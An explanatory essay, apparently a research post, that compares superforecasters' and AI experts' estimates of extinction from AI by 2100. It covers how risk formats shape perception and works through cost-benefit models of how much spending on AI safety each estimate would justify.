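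The format mattered more for larger risks, accounting for about 6% of the variation in ratings at 0.1%, 12% at 1% and 17% at 5%. The superforecasters' figure lies between 0.1% and 1%, and the experts' between 1% and 5%. If ratings of extinction risk follow the same pattern, writing both forecasts as "1 in X" would add more alarm to the experts' figure than to the superforecasters', widening the apparent gap.

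In another part of the survey, each participant saw only one risk of death, and its size made little difference to how worried they said they would be about activities such as shopping in a busy supermarket. Average worry was 4.5 out of 7 among people who saw a 0.01% risk, 4.9 among those who saw 2%, and 5.2 among those who saw 20%. So a risk 2,000 times as high added only 0.7 to the average. Some of this worry was about infecting other people, which a low personal risk wouldn't remove. Even so, someone who reads only the superforecasters' figure may be about as worried as someone who reads only the experts'.

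### Counting deaths or survivors

Primary care physicians were much less willing to take a medication when the same benefit was described as a higher chance of avoiding death instead of a percentage cut in risk, according to *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*. In the study, the doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication to prevent a cardiovascular death over the next ten years. Of the 132 who read that it would cut the risk by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Of the 136 who read that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said they would. In a second case, about a higher-risk patient, the shares were 86% and 16%.

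Those survival chances are close to the tournament's, which were 97% for the experts and 99.6% for the superforecasters. In the format that persuaded most of the doctors, the same gap would be an 87% cut in risk from the experts' estimate to the superforecasters'.

The study changed two things at once, though. "Cut by 50%" is a relative figure with no starting point, while "from 98% to 99%" gives both levels and counts survivors. Doctors who read only that the risk would halve could not know that it started at only 2%. Some of them might have decided against the drug if they had known, even without any mention of survival.

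Freeman and colleagues separated the two changes by showing people the same risk on matching scales, one for deaths and one for survivors. None of the planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But the survival scale did confuse people, and in an exploratory analysis, those who saw it had half the odds of correctly giving the expected number out of 10,000 as those who saw the death scale.

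A more recent set of experiments, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), found clearer effects. In three of four scenarios, people thought side effects were more likely when told how many patients would get them rather than how many wouldn't. Frequencies also made side effects seem more likely than percentages did. But the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, so nobody could have entered the correct answer for the two medicines with stated risks of 0.1% and 0.01%. An estimate of 0.38% couldn't be entered on that scale either.

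### From medicine to extinction

Doctors can count the deaths when 3 in 100 patients die, but there is only one Earth, so "3 in 100" for extinction expresses a degree of belief. Participants in the medical studies were also judging a treatment or a personal danger, whereas someone reading about the tournament has to judge how far two groups of forecasters disagree.

Research on weather forecasts gives another reason for caution. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a series of experiments in which matching the presentation to the decision people had to make mattered most. Choosing between positive and negative wording, or between frequencies and probabilities, mattered much less. In a separate weather study, people understood probabilities better than frequencies, contrary to earlier research.

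These effects probably have the same general direction in forecasts of extinction, but their sizes may differ. A survival format might not change readers' minds about AI as often as it changed the doctors' minds about a drug.

### Asking for a number

Format also affects the estimates people give. If "1 in 100" feels bigger than "1%", a person will express the same sense of danger with a lower estimate as a frequency than as a percentage. Freeman and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to estimate the risk of death for five fictional patients. The average estimated risk was highest when people answered with a percentage, lower with a number out of 100, and lowest with a number out of 1,000.

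In a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. FRI then gave the same people a list of rare events and their probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" answer. The new median was 1 in 30 million. This change is smaller than the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters in percentage points, but in log-odds it is 19 bits, more than six times the gap.

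The list of examples may explain most of the difference. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny. As of that interview in 2024, FRI hadn't repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts, who have more practice with small probabilities or more settled views about AI. So we don't know whether their estimates of 0.38% and 3% would fall in the same way.

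Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

### Probability weighting

Even a reader who understands a percentage may still give it more or less weight than its mathematical value. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. It includes *probability weighting*, the idea that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller.

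Zhang and Maloney later proposed a simple formula for such distortions, which *Probabilistic Inference* sets out. It is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of weighted probability = γ × log-odds of p + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀

Here p is the stated probability, p₀ is the one probability that a person doesn't distort, and γ is the slope. A slope of 1 means no distortion, and a slope below 1 pulls every probability towards p₀. Zhang and Maloney fitted the formula successfully to data from a range of studies, but the slope varies from person to person. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency*, 22 people estimated how often something had appeared on a screen. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, while a few did the reverse.

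Suppose p₀ is 40% and γ is 0.6. The log-odds of the superforecasters' 0.38% are −5.57 and those of 40% are −0.41, so the weighted log-odds are 0.6 × (−5.57) + 0.4 × (−0.41), or about −3.5. That corresponds to a probability of 2.9%. The same steps turn the experts' 3% into 9.6%. Other slopes give these results:

| Slope (γ) | 0.38% counts as | 3% counts as | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
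| 0.6 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 (no distortion) | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.14% | 1.6% | 1.5 | 12 |

A reader with a slope of 0.6 would treat the superforecasters' forecast much as an undistorted reader would treat the experts'. The gap between the groups would grow in percentage points but shrink as a ratio. In log-odds, the formula multiplies the gap by the slope γ, whatever the value of p₀, so the gap would shrink from 3.0 bits to 1.8.

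The forecasters may have distorted their own estimates too. FRI noted in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overweight them once someone asks about them. The tournament asked about them for months. If both groups' answers reflected a slope of 0.6, their underlying beliefs would be about 0.012% for superforecasters and 0.40% for AI experts. These are only 0.39 percentage points apart, but one is 33 times the other. The slope of 0.6 is illustrative, since nobody has measured how either group weights the probability of extinction.

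### The tournament in the press

Early coverage mostly gave absolute percentages and compared them only in words. In July 2023, The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* had a subheading saying that superforecasters "are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the article's main figures, the tournament's medians for AI catastrophe and extinction, as percentages. Readers had to divide to learn that the experts' medians were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

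The word "optimistic" can describe a wide range of probabilities. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%, which is 39 times the superforecasters' median.

Melton's article in the magazine Luckbox, *Phew! The Odds of Human Extinction by 2100 Do Not Exceed 6%!*, presented the experts' median for extinction from any cause as an upper limit, although about half of the experts gave a higher number. The headline's relief also depends on the format, because a 6% chance sounds less reassuring when written as about 1 in 17.

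Karger compared the groups by ratio in the 2024 interview. Experts were six times as concerned as superforecasters about extinction from any cause, but only about twice as concerned about catastrophe, so Karger suggested that the groups were closer on catastrophe. In percentage points, however, they were further apart on catastrophe, by 11 points compared with 5 for extinction.

### Both figures and the ratio

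A report can avoid most of these problems by giving both estimates and their ratio in one sentence, such as "Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or 38 in 10,000, and AI experts put it at 3%, or 300 in 10,000, about eight times as high." The two percentages show that both groups consider extinction unlikely, and readers can calculate the other formats from them, which they can't do from a ratio or a difference alone. The ratio is still worth including because few readers will stop to divide 3 by 0.38.

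The frequencies help because 0.38% is an awkward number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, and recommends giving more than one format. Freeman and colleagues advise giving a percentage first and then a frequency out of 10,000, because one format makes risks seem higher and the other makes them seem lower, so the two balance. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions about Taking Statins* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial of different ways to describe the drugs' effects, and also favours frequencies.

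The people Freeman and colleagues interviewed thought that too many numbers at once would probably be confusing. That is a good reason to leave out survival chances and expected deaths unless a particular decision depends on them.

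## Do both estimates justify large spending on reducing the risk?

If a safety measure cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, the United States alone could justify paying up to $1.8 trillion for it based on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and up to $14.5 trillion based on the experts' estimate of 3%. The superforecasters' figure depends much more on the assumptions used. It becomes very small if the deaths would come late in the century, and it is often zero in a leading economic model of the problem.

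### The break-even formula

A measure breaks even when its cost equals the expected value of the lives it saves:

break-even cost = risk × fraction of the risk removed × people × value per life

The last term is the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies estimate this amount mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

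There are about 340 million Americans, so a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth

0.38% × 10% × 340 million × $14.2 million = $1.8 trillion

on the superforecasters' figure, and

3% × 10% × 340 million × $14.2 million = $14.5 trillion

on the experts'. American output is roughly $29 trillion a year, so these sums are about 6% and 50% of one year's output. Per person, they come to $5,400 and $42,600. A measure that costs more than the first sum and less than the second is worthwhile only if the experts are right.

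The calculation excludes people outside the United States and AI disasters that leave survivors. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed a tenth of the population, and the measure also prevented a tenth of those catastrophes, the sums would rise to $2.7 trillion and $18.8 trillion.

### Deaths late in the century

The money would be spent now, but the deaths might be decades away. Government economists discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year, and the percentage makes a large difference over 74 years. The Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 7%, a dollar of benefit in 2100 is worth less than one cent today, and the two break-even sums would fall to $12 billion and $97 billion if all the deaths came in 2100.

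That is too severe, because both groups thought some of the risk would come earlier. The next table uses their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, spreads the risk evenly between those dates, and discounts everything to 2026:

| Discount rate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 trillion | $14.5 trillion | 7.9 |
| 2% | $0.77 trillion | $7.6 trillion | 9.9 |
| 3% | $0.52 trillion | $5.9 trillion | 11 |
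| 7% | $0.15 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 18 |

Discounting lowers both sums but widens the ratio between them, because the superforecasters expect a larger share of their risk to come after 2050.

The Department of Transportation raises the value it places on a life as real incomes grow, which partly offsets discounting. If that value rose by 1.5% a year, a 3% discount rate would have about the same effect as a 1.5% rate applied to a constant value.

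Whether the spending is justified also depends on whose deaths count. Someone who is 40 today would be 114 in 2100, so most of the people whom a late extinction would kill haven't been born. A government that cared only about its present citizens would give little weight to the risk of a late extinction, which makes up nearly all of the risk that superforecasters estimate.

### A price taken from small risks

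What people will pay to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 may be a poor guide to what they would pay for larger cuts. Removing a tenth of the superforecasters' risk would lower each American's chance of death by about 4 in 10,000, which is close to the changes researchers study. Removing a tenth of the experts' risk would lower it by 30 in 10,000, and removing all of the experts' risk by 300 in 10,000. The formula values that last reduction at $426,000 per American, five times the country's yearly output per person.

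Hardly anyone could pay that much, at least not quickly. Each extra dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last, so multiplying a small payment by 300 overstates what people would pay. The overstatement is larger for the experts' figure, so the true gap between the two break-even costs is probably narrower than the formula gives.

The loss of everyone at once is a reason to spend more. A wage premium for dangerous work measures what people want to be paid for risking their own lives in a society that will carry on without them, and the formula treats extinction as 340 million such deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everybody would be many times worse than one that killed 99%, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. The deaths themselves may also be worse than those in ordinary accidents. British and American officials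 have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than accidental ones, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. How much to add for the end of humanity is a moral judgement that studies of wages can't settle.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones presents a model that deals with the problem of unaffordable sums. He takes AI's development as given and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount, however. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also slightly above the Covid death rate, but it covers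 most of a century.

In the model, people live through one dangerous period of ten years. They spend a share s of their income on safety in each of those years, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk that remains is

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αs)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effectively spending reduces that part. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is 0.5. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so α is 6.93.

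People choose s to balance the pleasure of consuming now against the chance of living on. With Jones's assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, the best choice satisfies

e^(αs) = α × φ × δ₀ × L × (1 − s)²

where L is the value of the life that remains after the ten years, measured in years of consumption. It is about 122, from a value of life of $10 million. The factor (1 − s)² keeps the answer affordable, because it shrinks as people give up more of their income.

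With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 4.23 × (1 − s)², and the two sides are equal when s is 15.8%. So people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With the superforecasters' risk of 0.38%, the 4.23 becomes 1.61 and the best spending is 5.3% of GDP a year, or about $1.5 trillion for the United States. With the experts' 3%, it becomes 12.7 and the best spending is 27.4%, or about $7.9 trillion. The experts' risk is 7.9 times the superforecasters', but the best spending is only 5.2 times as high.

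Very small risks justify no spending at all in this model. The left-hand side is never below 1, so the equation has no positive solution unless the number in front of (1 − s)² is above 1. At the baseline settings, that requires a risk of at least 0.24%, which isn't far below the superforecasters' figure. Several of the variations that Jones tries are enough to push it under the line. In this table the middle column gives Jones's own results, and the outer columns solve the same equation for the tournament's two medians:

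| Assumption | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.3% of GDP | 15.8% | 27.4% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 0 | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 0 | 7.2% | 30.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 0 | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 19.4% | 29.5% | 40.5% |

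It is hard to argue against large spending if the risk is 3%, as the experts estimate. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the justified amount could be anywhere from nothing to a fifth of national income, depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with settings drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in about a third, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

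This comparison overstates the case for spending based on the tournament's forecasts, because Jones's risk arrives within about a decade, while the forecasts spread the risk over the years to 2100. Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' forecasts imply a risk of about 0.54% per decade, and the superforecasters' imply about 0.015%. In the baseline model, the experts' figure supports spending 9% of GDP a year, and the superforecasters' supports spending nothing. After 2050, the superforecasters' risk rises to about 0.07% per decade, still well below the 0.24% threshold.

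This isn't a decisive argument against spending, even if the superforecasters' estimate is right. The model covers only one period, so it leaves out the value of research that is still useful thirty years later. The threshold also depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. If spending a year's GDP removed 99% of the removable risk, the top of Jones's range, the threshold would fall to 0.036%, and even a risk of 0.07% per decade would justify spending 1.4% of GDP.

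*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates how much a benevolent planner would pay to make AI completely safe. With the risk set at about 1%, to match the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year, for ever. The figure is high because AI in their model can raise economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would mean losing a far richer future as well as the present. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But no one can guarantee complete safety. The estimate shows how much eliminating the risk would be worth, but is much less informative about how far a given budget would reduce it.

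### Fixed cuts and proportional cuts

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the package would lower the chance of one in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

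World population will stay below 9 billion for the decade, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this at 7% for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, and get $646 billion, well above the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. Using the current official value of $14.2 million, with nothing else changed, would double the $646 billion estimate to $1.3 trillion.

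The size of the risk doesn't appear anywhere in that calculation, so it gives $646 billion on either group's estimate. But the two groups shouldn't accept a cut of 0.1 points equally readily. For extinction from AI by 2100, 0.1 points is about a quarter of the superforecasters' risk and a thirtieth of the experts':

| Measure | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 points | removes 26% of it | removes 3.3% of it |
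| Value to the US, undiscounted | $4.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | cuts 0.038 points | cuts 0.3 points |
| Value to the US, undiscounted | $1.8 trillion | $14.5 trillion |

Assuming that a measure cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points obscures the disagreement about how large the risk is, because the same cut requires a more effective measure if the risk is smaller. The 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley prefer is larger than the superforecasters' entire estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

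Their package covers more than AI, so it's fairer to compare it with the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 averages about 0.13% per decade, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about three quarters of the risk. On the 6% from experts across all fields, it would remove about an eighth. The true shares would be smaller, because the 0.1 points also covers disasters that kill 5 billion people but not everyone.

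Shulman and Thornley start from much higher risks than the superforecasters do. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together, these give a risk of 17% for the century and 1.85% for a decade, so the cut they assume is about a twentieth of the decade's risk. Removing the same share of the AI extinction risk would be worth about $1 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate and $7.8 trillion on the experts', before discounting.

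AI is only a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion over the decade. Either estimate easily justifies spending on that scale. Without discounting, $10 billion pays for itself if it removes one part in 1,800 of the risk estimated by superforecasters, or one part in 14,500 of the risk estimated by experts. At a 7% discount rate, it must remove one part in 150 or one part in 2,700, respectively.

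### How much of the risk can money remove?

Every calculation so far assumes a figure for how much the spending would reduce the risk, but nobody has measured this. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones picks a round number and tests a wide range around it. All three acknowledge that they are guessing, and they have no data to rebut a reader who thinks safety research achieves almost nothing.

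More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulates an AI company that divides its computing power between building stronger models, making them safer and serving customers. If the company uses less computing power for customers and more for safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. When the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes these results as a scenario built from risk judgements, "rather than estimated catastrophe probabilities".

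Gan's model illustrates why it might be better to assume that safety research cuts risk proportionally. In the model, safety knowledge scales down every later danger, so the same research removes roughly half of the accumulated hazard whether that hazard is large or small. Halving the tournament's estimates would take the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.19% and the experts' 3% to 1.5%. However, the proportional cut follows from how Gan set up the model and is not a finding about real laboratories.

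Safety spending could also do harm. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can make AI more capable, which can bring dangerous systems closer. Similarly, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for that reason. If some safety spending raises the risk, the break-even formula gives it a negative value, which is larger in size with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'.

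Jones's assumption about effectiveness may be too pessimistic for small budgets. With the baseline settings, spending $1.8 billion a year for ten years would remove only about 0.04% of the removable risk. That may be right if AI safety mostly requires costly precautions across the whole economy. But if a few hundred good researchers could solve an important part of the problem, the first billions would achieve far more than the formula predicts, and neither group's estimate would rule out spending them.

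### Other ways to save lives

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still not be the best use of the money. Shulman and Thornley compare their package with other US government measures to save American lives, such as transport and environmental regulation, and find it cheaper than many of them. The official value of a life is a generous standard for that comparison.

A donor who could spend the money anywhere needs a much stricter test. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria. Cutting the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would save, on average, about 3 million of the 8 billion people alive if the superforecasters are right, and 24 million if the experts are. To save lives as cheaply as bed nets do, it would have to cost no more than about $15 billion by the superforecasters' estimate, or $120 billion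 by the experts'.

Those sums are about a hundredth of the American break-even costs, even though they count the whole world. Nets couldn't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars at the same price, so the comparison applies to the next few billion, not to a large national programme. The comparison also gives no weight to future generations, which are the reason many people care about extinction.

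### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction can make it less urgent to act, because saving humanity from one danger gains less time if it is likely to die out soon anyway. People who count future generations often assume that a higher risk makes acting more urgent.

In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

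v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r were 0.38%, the future would be worth 262 centuries like this one. If r were 3%, it would be worth 32.

Now suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is this century plus everything expected after it. Multiply the two and the risk cancels out:

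f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century on either estimate, because the experts' risk is 7.9 times as large but the future it threatens is shorter by the same factor. A fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points, however, is worth 0.26 centuries at the superforecasters' 0.38% and only 0.03 centuries at the experts' 3%, so someone who is less worried about extinction should pay more for it.

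This result assumes that the risk stays constant forever. Many people who think the risk is high believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a tenth of today's risk would be worth 0.38 centuries on the superforecasters' figure and 3 centuries on the experts', so the two values would again differ by a factor of 7.9.

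Thorstad accepts the mathematics of this reply but doubts its factual assumptions. The dangerous period would have to be short and the later risk very low, and Thorstad finds little reason to expect growing wisdom or wealth to bring about either. Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers. This is a weakness when the danger is AI, because surviving the arrival of advanced AI might be what ends the perilous period.

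Another reply is that the long-run risk may never have been high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's assumption of a 0.1% risk a year, or nearly 10% a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. Even a small chance of a safe future is also enough to matter. Suppose you accept the experts' 3% and think there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay there forever, but a 1% chance that it will drop to 0.01% after this century. Removing a tenth of today's risk is worth about 0.4 centuries, four times as much as in the simple version.

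Thorstad's argument has little effect on the American break-even sums or on most of Jones's results, because these come from the value that people put on their own lives. Dying in an AI disaster in 2040 is just as bad for the victims whether humanity would otherwise last ten more centuries or a thousand. It does matter for any result that includes extra value for later generations, such as the last row of the table of Jones's results.

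### What the world spends now

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 tally of grant-makers, lists about $0.55 billion in AI safety grants for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Future growth may depend on the AI industry's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings.

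The tally leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so the full total is higher, though probably not enormously so, judging by staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year, compared with 400 in 2022. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at the companies and called their investment in safety roles "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. OpenAI had promised more in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to research how to control superintelligent AI.

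The expected grants for 2026 are about 0.006% of American GDP. Jones finds spending 1% of GDP justified in most simulations, which would be about $290 billion a year, or 160 times the expected grants. For a risk of 0.38%, the baseline model gives 5.3% of GDP, or about 850 times the expected grants.

Whether the present budget is worthwhile is a much easier test than whether trillions would be. This table gives the share of the extinction risk that one year's grants of $1.8 billion would have to remove in order to break even:

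| Standard | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| American lives at $14.2 million, undiscounted | 1 part in 10,000 | 1 part in 80,000 |
| The same, discounted at 7% a year | 1 part in 840 | 1 part in 15,000 |
| All lives, at the $5,000 cost of saving one with bed nets | 1 part in 84 | 1 part in 670 |

Both estimates easily justify the present budget, and even one several times larger, by the US government's standard. The decision is harder for a donor who could fund bed nets instead. To match bed nets, ten years of grants at the 2026 level would have to remove about 12% of the risk if the superforecasters are right, but only 1.5% if the experts are.

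## Which decisions depend on which estimate is right?

The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% matters to a decision only if the decision would change at some level of risk between the two. A government that would ban a technology only if the risk of extinction were above 10% doesn't need to know which group is right, because both estimates are below that. The same is true if its threshold is 0.1%, because both estimates are above it.

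### A $50 billion programme

Suppose the US government is considering a $50 billion programme that would remove a thousandth of the risk. By the break-even formula, its value is

risk × 0.001 × 340 million people × $14.2 million

That comes to $18 billion on the superforecasters' figure and $145 billion on the experts', so the programme is a waste of money if the superforecasters are right and a bargain if the experts are. Setting its value equal to its cost gives the cut-off, the risk at which the choice flips:

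$50 billion / (0.001 × 340 million × $14.2 million) = 1.04%

If the same programme cost $10 billion, the cut-off would be 0.21% and both estimates would support it. At $200 billion, the cut-off would be 4.1% and neither estimate would support it.

Whether the two groups disagree about a decision can also depend on other assumptions. Discounting future deaths at 3% a year, and using each group's own view of when the risk arrives, lowers the programme's value to $5 billion for superforecasters and $59 billion for experts, so the groups still disagree. At 7%, the values are $1.5 billion and $27 billion, and both groups should turn the programme down.

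The rule applies to yes-or-no choices. For decisions about how much to spend, almost any difference in the estimated risk changes the answer at least a little, as in Jones's model of safety spending.

### What an answer would be worth

Funding the programme loses $31.7 billion if the superforecasters are right ($50 billion minus $18.3 billion) and gains $94.8 billion if the experts are. A government that gives each estimate an even chance of being right should go ahead, because the average is a gain of $31.6 billion.

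Suppose the government could find out beforehand which estimate is right. There is a 50% chance that the experts' estimate is right, in which case the government would fund the programme and gain $94.8 billion. Otherwise it would keep its money. Its average gain would be $47.4 billion, which is $15.8 billion more than if it decided without knowing. The government should therefore pay at most $15.8 billion to settle the disagreement before making this one decision.

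The answer is worth less if the government already leans heavily one way. If it gives the experts a 10% chance of being right, it would reject the programme, and an answer would be worth $9.5 billion. The value peaks at about $24 billion when the government gives the experts a 25% chance, because funding and not funding then look equally good.

Real research would give only partial evidence, and weak evidence can be worth nothing. Suppose a study picks the right group 70% of the time. Starting from even chances, a result in the superforecasters' favour would lower the experts' chance of being right to 30%, which is still above 25%, so the government would fund the programme whatever the study found. A study that is right 80% of the time could change the decision, but would be worth only $3.2 billion. Such evidence may be hard to get, since even the best question from FRI's 2023 study would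 barely have narrowed the disagreement between sceptics and worried participants.

### Slowing or stopping AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year people use it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI is therefore worthwhile at the start only if the yearly risk is less than a sixth of 10%, or about 1.67%.

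Near that cut-off, a small difference in risk can change the decision. On one common assumption about how people value extra money, a yearly risk of 1% would justify using AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction by the end, in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2% a year, people should switch it off immediately. The tournament's estimates, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, are about 0.005% and 0.04% a year. Both are far below the cut-off, so neither would justify an immediate shutdown.

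The other model compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, it grows by 10%, but there is a single chance at the start that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Welfare depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

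When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is now 6. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth would provide much of that improvement without AI. Total wellbeing over all future years, with later years weighted less, is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. AI is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, or 95.1%, which makes the highest acceptable extinction risk 4.9%.

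Jones calculates these cut-offs for different values of γ and different benefits from AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Only two of the nine cut-offs are between 0.38% and 3%. Both are for people with a γ of 3 and an AI that makes them richer without helping them live longer. In those two cases, adopting AI is worthwhile at the superforecasters' estimate but not at the experts'. In the other seven, it is worthwhile at both.

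Solving the equation for other values of γ shows that, with 10% growth and no medical benefits, the disagreement matters when γ is between about 2.5 and 6.2. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses values from 0.7 to 2 and describes that range as wide enough to cover reasonable estimates from earlier research. Both groups' estimates put the risk at an acceptable level throughout that range.

Growth of 10% a year is a very generous assumption, though. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth only to 4%, the cut-off falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the two estimates again lead to different choices. The same is true if AI raises growth to between about 2.2% and 4.7%.

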